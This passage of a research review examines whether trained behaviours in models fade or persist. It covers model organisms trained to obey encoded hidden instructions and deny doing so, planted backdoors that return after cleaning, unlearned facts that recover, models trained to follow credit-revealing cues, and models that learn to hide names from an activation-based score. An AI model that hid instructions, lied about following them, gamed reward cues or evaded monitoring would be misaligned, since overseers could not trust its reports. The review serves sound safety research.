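Safety researchers often build model organisms, which are models with a known bad behavior, to test methods of detecting or removing such behavior. The behavior has to survive long enough for the method to act on it, but Basani, Tan and Li (2026) found in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that it often doesn't.

Researchers used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to follow instructions hidden in the prompt in encoded form, such as a request to answer in Polish, and to deny doing so when asked. The model followed 81.8% of the hidden instructions. After fine-tuning on 500 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it followed about 8%. The rate barely changed with more examples, up to 4,000.

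This is one of the sharpest drops to a plateau on record, but the first measurement after the start came at 500 examples, so the shape of the drop is unknown. It is also unclear whether any effect of the training remains at 8%, because a Llama model without special training might decode and follow some of the hidden instructions. Basani and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

The collapse is more surprising because the original training mixed 43,000 hidden-instruction examples with 430,000 Alpaca chat examples. The model could learn both behaviors, and it lost the old one once training no longer included examples of it. A tiny network that learned arithmetic tasks in sequence also forgot the old tasks only when nothing in the data supported them.

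The model might have lost only the ability to decode the instructions. To check this, Basani and colleagues tested a simpler case, a model trained never to say the word "smile". After 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in 175 of 200 conversations designed to elicit it. An edited belief lasted somewhat better. A model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal in 2024 expressed that belief on 77% of questions before Alpaca training and 29% afterward. But this was a different model, so the type of behavior may not be why the belief lasted longer.

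Such losses can make honesty training look more effective than it is. After one kind of honesty training, the share of hidden instructions that the model admitted to following rose from 0.6% to 58.5%. But by then it was following only 8% of them, so most of the confessions were false. It also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no hidden instruction.

Desirable behavior can be just as fragile. De la Fuente (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a trained alignment behavior but leave the model's capabilities intact. Stable capability scores are therefore weak evidence that a recently taught behavior has survived.

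### Why the results disagree

In some studies, backdoors survive training meant to remove them, while in others, the trained behavior vanishes after 500 ordinary examples. Differences in the later training explain part of this contrast. In the Llama replication, the same models kept or lost the phrase depending on the style of the new answers, although the learning rate was also lower for pirate-style answers than for ordinary ones. A behavior that survives one kind of continued training may therefore still disappear under another.

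How researchers install a backdoor also affects how well it lasts. The replication team later planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, installing each one both by training all the weights and with LoRA. The LoRA versions were much more fragile. This fits the rapid loss in Basani and colleagues' models, which also used LoRA. But LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoors by training all the weights and still saw 80% to 93% of the success disappear.

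Model size explains less about how long backdoors last than *Sleeper Agents* seemed to suggest. The replication used supervised fine-tuning, under which durability shows no consistent trend with size. This does not directly contradict Anthropic's result, because Anthropic compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. Distilled reasoning did not make backdoors more durable in the replication or in the 15 later cases. The particular backdoor did matter, since some of the 15 lasted even when planted with LoRA and others faded even when planted by training all the weights. But the researchers found no clear rule for which kinds of backdoor, such as hateful or friendly phrases, last.

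Recency alone also does not explain why a planted behavior fades. The same team taught a Llama model the answers to a public knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers. This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because memorized answers may need smaller changes to the weights than a new way of behaving.

Planted behaviors may also fade because most of these experiments train on answers written by a different model, which may change the weights more than the model's own answers would. This explanation is still largely untested. De la Fuente found that training on another model's outputs can damage capabilities, and that mixing in the model's own outputs prevents most of the damage. If the same is true of planted behavior, some of the fragile organisms would last longer if their training included their own answers. A commenter on Basani and colleagues'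 work proposed testing this by keeping the Alpaca questions but training on answers the model gave before the fine-tuning.

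## Relearning speed as a measure of what was kept

Once a backdoor stops responding to its trigger, its success rate can't show whether part of it remains in the weights. Ebbinghaus's savings method can detect what remains by testing whether the model relearns the backdoor faster than a matched model learns it for the first time.

### What a savings test has to control for

A model can relearn a fact quickly without remembering it, because it may already know the names and the possible answers, or be used to the form of the question. Psychologists developed a way to control for this in the 1970s. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) used a design by the psychologist Thomas Nelson in which 35 students memorized 20 pairs of a number and a noun. Two to four weeks later, the students tried to recall each noun from its number and then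 to match the numbers with the nouns. Of the pairs that a student had missed on both tests, the experimenters kept about half and shuffled the rest, giving each number a different noun. After studying everything once more, the students recalled 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the shuffled ones.

The numbers and nouns were equally familiar in both groups, so the 13-point difference must come from the links between them. This difference may overstate the savings, since a faint memory of an old pair could interfere with learning a new one. For pairs that the students could not recall but could still match, the difference was larger, at 60% against 27.3%.

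The starting score also affects how quickly a model reaches a target. Suppose a faded model answers 20% of the questions and an untaught model 0%, and both train until they reach 90%. The faded model may finish first only because it has less far to go. Measuring each model's gain from its own starting score removes this head start, but a model that still answers 95% of the questions can gain only five points, so its savings will look poor.

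Learners can also get faster or slower at learning in general. Murre and Chessa note that people get better at memorizing nonsense syllables as they get used to them, which is why Ebbinghaus practiced for a long time before his experiment. For networks, the usual safeguard is a comparison model with similar training. Using such a comparison, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that some deliberately unlearned models recover sooner than models retrained without the data.

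### Three histories for each fact

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built these controls into a single design. The materials were 576 invented facts, made from six relations (such as "element"), eight possible answers for each relation and twelve names for each answer. Zhou discarded any candidate fact for which the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already ranked the chosen answer first. Each remaining fact could have one of three histories:

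| History | First statement in training | Second statement in training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

In the control history, the model sees the name and the answer just as often, but never together. The wrong-answer history also gives it practice at answering the question about Myrorak's element. The main experiment used only the learned and control histories, and a second experiment added the wrong-answer history. Each fact had different histories in different models, so each model had learned some facts and served as its own control for others. A general readiness to learn would help with both groups of facts equally.

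All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no repetition of the old ones, so the forgetting was a side effect, not deliberate removal. Zhou measured the log-odds, in nats, of the right answer among the eight possible ones, and tracked how much higher this was for the learned facts than for the control facts.

This lead fell sharply early on and then partly recovered. With widely spaced tests, it seemed to be lowest at step 250, at 1.1 to 1.5 nats. More frequent tests put the low point between steps 75 and 125, at only 0.38 to 0.43 nats. A lead of 0.4 nats multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.5. If the right answer to a control question had a probability of 12.5%, the right answer to a learned question would have a probability of about 17.5%.

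Zhou chose step 100 for the main savings test, when forgetting was deep but not complete. Attempts to push forgetting further failed. Training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate reduced the lead to 0.09 nats, but the histories looked alike by then because the model had stopped working, and its perplexity on the stream had risen to about 1,900.

From step 100, Zhou retrained the model on one fact at a time, using two new statements of that fact, and tested it with differently worded prompts. If L(u) is the log-odds of the right answer after u updates, the gain is

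g(u) = L(u) − L(0)

The savings are the average gain for learned facts minus the average gain for control facts, measured after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. They came to 0.177 nats on the 192 facts Zhou reserved for the final test. The three runs gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, each with a 95% confidence interval above zero.

Practice at answering the question does not seem to explain the difference. Facts previously trained with a wrong answer gained no more than control facts (a difference of −0.002 nats), but the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning the right one and canceled out any benefit of practice. In the same experiment, learned facts again gained about 0.17 nats more than control facts, although the interval for one of the three runs included zero.

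Learned facts still started with higher scores at step 100, which could explain the savings if facts that start higher also gain more. Zhou therefore estimated the savings at equal starting scores and found that they were larger than the raw figure, at 0.22 to 0.26 nats, so the lead probably did not cause them. These estimates are less certain than the raw figure because they depend on how well the two groups' starting scores overlap.

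To express the result in training time, Zhou taught the model 192 facts that it had never seen. Half of them reached a probability of 90% within about four updates. Learned facts reached that level about 0.69 updates sooner than control facts, or about 18% of the time needed for a new fact. Fractions of an update come from interpolating between tests. The figure in nats subtracts the learned facts' head start, but the 18% includes it because every fact had to reach the same level.

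### Savings along the decay curve

Zhou repeated the savings test at ten points in the stream:

| Step | Savings (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4.89 |
| 25 | −2.72 |
| 50 | 0.21 |
| 75 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 125 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.16 |

The values at the start are large and negative because the model still knew the learned facts almost perfectly, so only the control facts had much room to improve. From step 50 to step 250, savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats, while the lead in the model's answers fell to about 0.4 nats and then climbed back above 1. During these steps, the strength of the behavior did not predict how much faster the model would relearn it. If the same holds for plateaus, two models whose behavior levels off at different strengths could have equal savings. With only three runs, though, a slight decline in savings could have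 gone unnoticed.

The same figures suggest that savings miss much of what the weights hold. Between the low point and step 250, the learned facts' lead grew by at least two-thirds of a nat, although none of them appeared in training. That growth must have come from differences already in the weights. Yet retraining at the low point produced an extra gain of only 0.18 nats. One possible reason is that a few updates on a single fact do little to undo a shift common to all the old facts, like the one Palit and colleagues described. Another is that the new statements soon teach the model the answer whether or not it had learned the fact before. The learned facts' advantage in probability was largest after about two updates and had almost disappeared after 16.

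Zhou had planned to compare the two histories at a point where they led the model to give practically the same answers. This required the two sets of answer probabilities to be within 0.03 of each other on a standard measure of distance, but they never came closer than about 0.042. Two models with the same history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart, so the limit was too strict for any pair of models to meet. Anyone matching a faded model with an untaught one needs to measure this variation between seeds first.

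The experiment tested one fairly small model on invented facts that it had only partly forgotten. It shows that a partly forgotten fact can leave a trace specific to its answer, but the effect is small, and Zhou does not claim that the percentage would be the same with another learning rate or training method.

### Facts that stay probable but go unanswered

Checking what a model kept by measuring log-probabilities takes less compute than relearning, because it needs no retraining. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some runs trained each fact on a single statement repeated in two formats, and others used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases and questions. After training on the last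 fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts in the runs with repeated statements and 46% in the runs with varied examples.

In a separate test, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten others. Accuracy on the first fact depended on the form of the later training. It was 8% to 9% when the ten came as repeated statements and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. How the model had learned the first fact hardly mattered. Repeated statements also move the weights farther, so the variety of the examples may not be the only cause. Either way, a low score after continued training can reflect the later training more than how well the model learned the fact.

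In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability of a plain statement of each of these facts and found that a median of about 69% of the increase from learning the fact remained. Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact learned later. Newer facts seem to have displaced the old ones in the model's answers without fully erasing them.

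Keeping 69% can still mean a large drop in probability, because the scale is logarithmic. If learning a fact raised the log-probability of its statement by 30 nats, keeping 69% of that gain means losing 9.3 nats. The statement is then about 11,000 times less probable than it was just after learning, though still far more probable than before learning.

The reference level is also weaker than Zhou's. O'Neill and colleagues compared the final model with the original one, not with a model that had learned the other 19 facts. Some of the remaining increase could therefore come from familiarity with the form of the statements, which later training kept reinforcing. They did not retrain the model on the lost facts, and they say their results do not show that the facts were recoverable.

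### A forgotten first language

Children adopted from abroad often lose their first language completely. Yet Korean-born adoptees who grew up in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound distinctions unusually fast as adults. Researchers often attribute such traces of a first language to a biological critical period in childhood. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary learning could produce similar traces in speech recognition models, which have no such period.

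The models had 109 million weights and learned from about 1,000 hours of recordings in each of three languages. In the main example, a model was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. The learning rate did not fall during the French training, so shrinking updates cannot explain any traces that lasted.

The researchers tracked the loss of German by connecting the model's encoder, which turns sound into internal features, to the old German decoder, which turns features into text. Accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates of training on French. The decoder scored 25.4% with shuffled audio, so it was getting almost no useful information from the encoder. This test shows only that the old decoder could no longer use the features, and a decoder newly trained on them might have done better.

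When the models trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French. The models with early English were therefore only about 2% faster than the French-only ones, so learning some other language before French explains little of the faster relearning.

Plantinga and colleagues also compared how the models arranged 500 German recordings internally. In the four lowest of the encoder's twelve layers, models with early German stayed slightly more similar to German-only models than French-only models were. This extra similarity leveled off at an average of 8.3% after about 15,000 updates on French. For models with early English it was 6.3%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The height of the plateau therefore hardly distinguished early German from early English,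 although the two led to clearly different relearning speeds.

On average, the trace of the first language was largest after 5,000 to 6,700 updates of exposure to it and had begun to shrink by 8,400, although in one of the four language pairs it kept growing.

To find which layers produced the savings, the researchers exchanged groups of encoder layers between models with early German and French-only models. They let the combined models adjust briefly to French, then retrained them on German. The savings shrank most when they exchanged the lowest layers. This is better evidence of which layers matter than the similarity measurements, because it tests what the layers contribute to relearning. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that the lowest layers keep their early form because everything above depends on them. The savings may therefore consist of features suited to German sounds rather than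 remembered German words.

### Repeated relearning

In 2019, Davidson and Mozer tracked relearning over ten rounds in a network that answered yes-or-no questions about pictures. In each round, they added one new task and trained the network on a mixture of old and new tasks until it reached 95% accuracy on all of them. Each time the network relearned an old task, it needed less training to return to 95%, and the amount fell roughly as a power law. The exception was the first task, which took more training to relearn in the second round than it had taken to learn.

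In copies of the network trained on the new task alone, performance decayed more slowly on tasks practiced in more rounds. By the last few rounds, performance on the first task hardly dropped when a new one arrived. A decay curve measured after a single period of learning may therefore overestimate how fast a well-practiced behavior fades.

But from the third task onward, the network also needed fewer and fewer examples to learn new tasks, so part of the faster relearning must have come from general skill. Task sequences that mixed questions about color, shape and texture gave similar results to sequences about only one of these. Davidson and Mozer concluded that the network had mainly learned to process images in general. Comparing old tasks with new ones in the same round does not fully separate this skill from memory, because the old tasks start each round near 95%.

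Mayo, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving*, found the same pattern when a network alternated between two image classification tasks. Early in training, the network did not recover quickly after a switch, but its recovery became faster with practice. The study did not compare it with a matched network that was new to the task. Each task also had its own output layer, which training on the other task did not change, so part of each skill could not be forgotten.

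### Faster learning without a stored answer

In people, savings (faster relearning) can occur even when the old memory does not return. In *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* (Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith, 2023), 40 volunteers learned to compensate for a cursor that moved at an angle of 30° from the direction of their hand, spent up to 800 trials with the cursor moving normally, and then learned to compensate again. One-minute pauses separated the part of the adjustment that fades within a minute from the part that lasts. Only the short-lived part developed faster the second time, while only the lasting part led to memory a day later. The volunteers' savings were therefore not a measure of long-term memory.

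Something similar could happen in a network if earlier training changed how strongly it responds to later examples. Zhou's design rules out a change that affects the whole model, because learned and control facts shared the same weights, but it does not fully rule out a change specific to one question. Training on Myrorak's element might have made that question more distinct inside the model, which would make any answer to it easier to learn. The wrong-answer history tests for this, but interference from the wrong answer could hide the effect.

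*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses a design that could help separate relearning from other causes of faster learning. A model first earns rewards for producing one sequence of two answers, and then copies of it learn different sequences in a new task. Relearning could explain faster learning of the practiced sequence, but not of a sequence that never earned rewards. The equivalent test for Zhou's facts would teach the model that Myrorak's element is some third substance. If the model also learned this faster than it learned a control fact, at least part of the savings would not depend on a stored answer.

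A savings score also does not show where the information is stored. Swapping layers can narrow down the location, as in the speech models. Another approach is to retrain the model on some of the old material and test it on the rest, as Zheng and colleagues did with their biographies. If the rest improves, that is good evidence that it was still stored, but a lack of improvement does not prove that it was erased. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) describe how the result depends on how a simple linear network forgot. Relearning some associations improves the others if the weights drifted at random, but makes them worse if the weights shrank toward zero. When all the weights shrink in proportion, though, the old pattern remains at lower strength, so the other associations can get worse in this test even though the network had not lost them.

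## Whether the plateau level predicts recovery

Two models can score the same on a faded behavior and still differ in how easily it returns. In the simple linear account of decay, models on equal plateaus can recover at speeds that differ a hundredfold. By contrast, in Zhou's savings test, savings stayed nearly constant while the strength of the behavior rose and fell. To test directly whether the plateau level predicts recovery, researchers can give models with the same output score identical further training and compare how much of the behavior comes back. If the results differ, the score alone does not predict recovery.

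Most such tests come from machine unlearning, the deliberate removal of chosen material from a trained model. The material to remove is the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. Unlearning is meant to take less computation than training a new model on the retain set alone, and to serve as a substitute for it. Experiments use the retrained model's performance as the reference level, and many unlearning methods come close to it on ordinary tests. Models with the same output but different histories are therefore easy to find. But results from deliberate removal may not carry over to incidental decay.

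### Recovery without the forgotten images

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They then used several unlearning methods to remove 500 images of airplanes. They chose atypical airplanes because a classifier recognizes a typical one whether or not it was trained on that image. A model retrained without the 500 images recognized slightly under half of them.

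Several methods lowered accuracy on the removed images to about the same level. The researchers then trained all the models on the retain set for ten passes at a low learning rate. The retrained model's accuracy barely changed, but some unlearned models' accuracy on the removed airplanes rose to nearly 100%, even though the models never trained on those images again. These included models unlearned with Random Relabeling, which trains on the removed images with random labels, and SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the removed images away from the original predictions.

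The retrained model had the same further training and did not improve, so new learning cannot explain the rise. The unlearned models must have kept information about the removed images even though their scores had reached the reference level, which means that a score at that level does not prove the information is gone.

The result also held for atypical images from all ten classes, for a larger network and for other image collections. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with new images from the same source. Retraining on familiar examples therefore seems to help, even when none are from the forget set.

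### Distance and barriers between weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a predictor in the weights. If unlearning moves a model only a short way, further training on the retain set may easily carry it back. They measured the distance

‖w_u − w_0‖

where w_0 stands for the original weights and w_u for the weights after unlearning. Methods that moved the weights farther generally resisted recovery better.

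They also tested linear mode connectivity, which describes what lies between two models. The researchers mixed the weights in different proportions,

w(t) = (1 − t)·w_0 + t·w_u

and measured accuracy as t went from 0 to 1. Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high all the way. If it drops in between, a barrier separates them. A barrier separated the original model from the retrained one, although both had started from the same random weights. There was no barrier between the original and the model unlearned with SCRUB, which recovered almost completely.

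Distance was a more reliable predictor than the barrier. One of the study's new methods deliberately created a large barrier but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted recovery less than methods that moved them far. The most resistant methods either added random noise to every weight before retraining on the retain set or directly rewarded distance from the original weights. These interventions make it more likely that distance contributes to resistance rather than merely accompanying it. They also gave the lowest accuracy on new images, so part of the resistance may come from general damage to the model. The evidence is a set of plots covering about a dozen methods, with no calculated correlation between distance and recovery.

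In one of the older methods that better resisted recovery, forgetting is a side effect of further training, as it is in decay. The method continues training on the retain set with ten times the original weight decay and never trains on the forget set. Without such a penalty on the weights, continued training did not remove the forget-set images at all. Decay through shrinking weights may therefore be harder to reverse than removal aimed at the model's output, though the evidence comes from one method on one kind of data.

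Distance also doesn't account for direction. A model could move far in directions that the old behavior doesn't depend on, leaving the behavior easy to restore. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that distance alone doesn't predict recovery well enough in language models and proposes a "forget-retain alignment gap" instead. In one of its experiments, the model that scored lower on a test of the forgotten material before retraining recovered far more afterward. That model, unlearned by a method called RMU, scored 0.035 before retraining, while one unlearned by a method called FRP scored 0.062. The FRP model's resistance came with a much lower score for general usefulness, 0.405 against 0.581 for the RMU model.

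### Cleaned backdoors that return

Researchers had already seen this pattern with backdoors. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied five cleaning methods to backdoored image classifiers, and all five reduced the attack success rate to a very low level. They then retrained the cleaned models for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger. The backdoor came back in all of the models, with an average recovery of about 82% and 85% for two of the best methods.

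The same retraining had little effect on models that had never contained the backdoor. It also had little effect after what Min and colleagues call exact purification, which trains a model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. In one setup, the attack success rate of the purified models rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. Exact purification is impractical because a defender seldom knows the trigger, but it shows that a low attack success rate can persist through retraining.

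Min and colleagues also mixed the weights of each cleaned model with those of the backdoored one. The backdoor has to stop working somewhere between the two, so the position of the barrier was more informative than its presence. After exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until the backdoored model supplied more than 80% of the mixture. With the other methods, the attack success rate had already passed 20% when the backdoored model supplied somewhat more than half.

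The researchers then designed a cleaning method that moves the model farther along this path. In the same setup, retraining raised the cleaned model's attack success rate only from 2.2% to 4.6%. This supports the idea that a model's position on the path affects recovery.

The backdoor could also return without any change to the weights. Small computed alterations to images with the trigger raised the attack success rate of the cleaned models by an average of 66 percentage points, but had little effect on models that had never had the backdoor. Much of the original drop in attack success must therefore have come from the backdoor becoming harder to activate rather than being erased, as with the planted phrase that came back when language models stopped talking like pirates.

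### An internal score for 398 models

A model's distance from its original weights doesn't show whether the old answers are still active inside it. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a score that measures this and calculated it for 398 public models. The models had learned facts about fictional authors, and eight unlearning methods had then been used to make them forget what they had learned about a tenth of the authors.

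The score, called J-Access, uses questions that refer to a removed author without giving the author's name. It counts only questions on which the model does not produce the name. For each of these, the researchers take the activity in a band of middle and late layers and translate it into tokens, using a linear approximation of what the remaining layers would do with it. The fact counts as accessible if any part of the name is among the ten highest-ranked tokens. If A is the share of accessible facts, the score is

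(A_model − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

A score of 1 means the names are as accessible as in the original model, and 0 means they are as accessible as in a model that never learned about these authors.

Of the 398 models, 85% were above the reference level, and 73% were significantly above it after a correction for the number of tests. The median score was 0.69. Models with similar outputs could have very different scores. The median was 0.00 for one method, NPO, and 1.00 for another.

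Song and colleagues tested whether the score predicts recovery by retraining a selection of the models on questions about some of the removed authors, then testing them on questions about the others. They gave the reference model the same training and subtracted its gains, leaving the recovery due to the earlier learning. They also counted the steps until the average probability of the right answers reached half its original level. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if there is no relation.

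| Outcome | Models compared | Correlation with the access score |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to recover | All retrained models | −0.70 |
| Extra recovery | All retrained models | +0.35 |
| Extra recovery | All, adjusted for output and general performance | +0.33 |
| Extra recovery | Within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| Extra recovery | Models that pass a standard test of forgetting | +0.18 |

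The correlation with steps is strong, but it may partly reflect a head start, because Song and colleagues controlled for the models' outputs only in the correlation with extra recovery. That correlation barely changed, so the score does add information beyond the outputs. A correlation of 0.33 still leaves most of the differences between models unexplained. When the score covered words from the answers as well as the authors' names, the correlation within each method rose to +0.71.

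The last row comes closest to comparing models with the same output, and it has the weakest correlation. Song and colleagues say only that the trend remains positive. A correlation of 0.18 is statistically significant at the usual level only with about 120 or more models. It is therefore unclear how useful the score is for models that already appear to have forgotten, where a predictor would be most valuable.

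### Whole models but not single facts

The access score did not predict which facts would return. With the direction of the prediction fixed in advance, it ranked a fact that came back above one that didn't 50.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best measure the researchers tried was the probability of the right answer before retraining, at 58.2%.

Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share. Retraining on a few facts then reopens the route for the others, and details of the retraining determine which of them cross the threshold. Such a block resembles the common shift that hid many old facts at once in Palit and colleagues' experiments. A measurement of the whole model could then predict average recovery without predicting whether any single fact recovers.

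### Training against the score

If models with low access scores also show low recovery, developers might train a model to lower its access score. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on the score to an unlearning method. The table compares the resulting models with others that they classified as shallow or deep using a separate depth score. The depth score comes from activation patching, which transfers internal activity between models to test whether it still carries the answer. A score near 1 indicates deep deletion.

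| Model | Access score | Depth score | Facts that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 35% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 39% |
| GradDiff, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80% |
| GradDiff, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 3% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 70% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0% |

The penalty lowered the access score, but more facts returned. The depth score hardly changed, so the models had probably learned to keep the names out of the measured activity without deleting what supported recovery. The penalty also lowered the models' general performance from 0.53 to 0.47.

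No single measure in the study fully predicted recovery. The model without the penalty and the shallow GradDiff model had similar access scores, yet 28% of the facts returned in one and 80% in the other. The depth score separated these two models much better. It did less well elsewhere. A model produced by another method had a depth score of 0.81, close to those of the penalized models, but only 2% of its facts returned.

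Unlearning trains a model to do badly on the forget set, so a low output score there may be a poor guide to recovery, for the same reason that the penalized access score was. Continued training on unrelated data does not train the model to score low, so output scores might predict recovery better after incidental decay than after unlearning.

### Forgetting that cannot be reversed

Some unlearned models do not recover, but this can mean that unlearning has ruined them. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 100 removal requests in a row to Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, and then retrained it on the removed text. Before unlearning, the model correctly predicted 78.9% of tokens in the text to be removed and 65.5% in other text. The table shows the results at three learning rates for one method, which trains on random labels.

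| Learning rate | Removed text, after unlearning | Removed text, after retraining | Other text, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.4% | 80.5% | 65.3% |
| 0.000005 | 0.1% | 80.8% | 65.3% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 2.8% |

All three models scored almost zero after unlearning, but two recovered completely and one did not recover at all. A model that scored higher after unlearning could even end up lower after retraining. One model, unlearned with a different method at the highest learning rate, still scored 64.3% on the removed text, but retraining left it at 60.7%, well below the two models that recovered from near zero.

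Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible when the model recovers and irreversible when it does not. They could tell the two apart by comparing the model's internal activity before and after unlearning. Their measures included how closely each layer's main direction of activity matched the original and how similar the activity patterns were overall. Both stayed high in models that recovered and fell across many layers in models that did not.

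In the irreversible cases, accuracy on other text collapsed too, so these measurements detect general destruction rather than the loss of one behavior alone. The experiment also has no matched model that never saw the removed text. Since accuracy after retraining sometimes exceeded its original level, some of the apparent recovery must have been new learning.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) separates the two kinds of damage by measuring structural change on the forgotten material and on general text. Among 11 versions of a Llama model, those with a larger change on the forgotten material tended to recover more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Versions with large changes on general text recovered little because the whole model had collapsed. Part of the correlation is almost unavoidable, since some versions had barely changed and so had little lost accuracy to recover.

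### Changes that resist relearning

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the directions of a model's internal activity to try to explain why a behavior does not return in a model that otherwise works. On the forget set, this activity varies a lot along a few directions, called the dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called the minor components. Dominant components reflect what many examples have in common, while minor ones are more specific to particular examples.

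Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes in the minor components were much more persistent. According to a linear approximation, the share of a change that T steps of retraining reverse is about

1 − e^(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variance of the activity along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one, 50 steps reverse 99% of the first change and 5% of the second. This is the same kind of formula that gives steep and flat directions different rates of decay.

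Xiao and colleagues used the idea to build an unlearning method called MCU, which removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it on four-option questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, they retrained each model on 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 20%, which shared little information with the first group. These are the results for cybersecurity:

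| Method | General knowledge test | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| NPO | 60.6% | 23.9% | 57.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking disrupts the output of the feed-forward layers, and CIR removes dominant components from the gradient. After unlearning, every model scored close to 25%, the level expected from guessing. After retraining, one regained nearly all its lost accuracy and another regained less than a fifth. The most resistant model kept almost all its general knowledge, so a general collapse does not explain its resistance.

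Resistance also persisted when the researchers trained the model to reproduce the original model's internal activity, a more direct attack on this kind of unlearning. But the result depends on how the dominant components are defined. In the biology test, leaving the average activity out of that definition increased the retraining gain from 3.6 to 18.7 percentage points, which was larger than the gain without MCU. The experiments also did not include a model that had never learned the material, so they do not show whether the remaining gain comes from memory or from new learning.

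If the account applies to incidental decay, it predicts that losses from some parts of a decay curve will be easier to reverse than losses from others. Changes along directions that many facts share should happen and reverse quickly, while changes specific to single facts should happen slowly and be harder to undo. Palit and colleagues found roughly this division in their small network. Two models at the same plateau level could then recover differently if one lost the behavior quickly and the other lost it slowly.

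### The later training data

Recovery also depends on what the model learns next, so no property of the model alone can predict it completely. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed information about ten fictional authors from a Llama 2 model. They then tried to restore the authors' full names with two kinds of harmless data: other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and questions asking for different authors' full names in the same sentence form as the test.

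Questions of the same form restored more names than questions about the same authors did, with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning with one method, questions about the same authors restored no names even after many steps, while questions of the same form restored names within a few. SCRUB suppressed the names earliest and so looked best on the output test, but the names came back most easily in its models.

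Earlier work had found that data on a related topic caused more recovery than unrelated data. Yoon and colleagues showed that the related datasets were larger and that models had trained on them for more steps. When they equalized the number of steps and counted the best score at any step, most of the difference disappeared. In one case, filler text in imitation Latin restored about as much as passages on the forgotten subject.

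Harmless training does not always bring a behavior back. An ongoing project on hidden objectives trained three language models to follow planted cues in multiple-choice questions, such as code that reveals which answer will earn credit. After fine-tuning on correct answers, with the cues still present, the models followed the cues 83% less often on average. Later fine-tuning on other questions reduced this rate further. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, removed almost none of the cue-following in eight of nine conditions.

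In the ninth condition, that method lowered the rate from 99% to 31%, and later preference training raised it again to 90.5%. The model had already followed 88.5% of these cues before anyone planted the objective, so it may have been returning to its original behavior rather than recovering the planted objective.

The project's evidence that fine-tuning truly erased the objective is that the fine-tuned models followed the cues about as often as models that never had it. This is not enough to establish erasure, because some of the image classifiers also matched their reference model and then recovered. A stronger test would train both the fine-tuned models and the models that never had the objective on it, then compare how quickly they learn it.

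### Models that never learned the material

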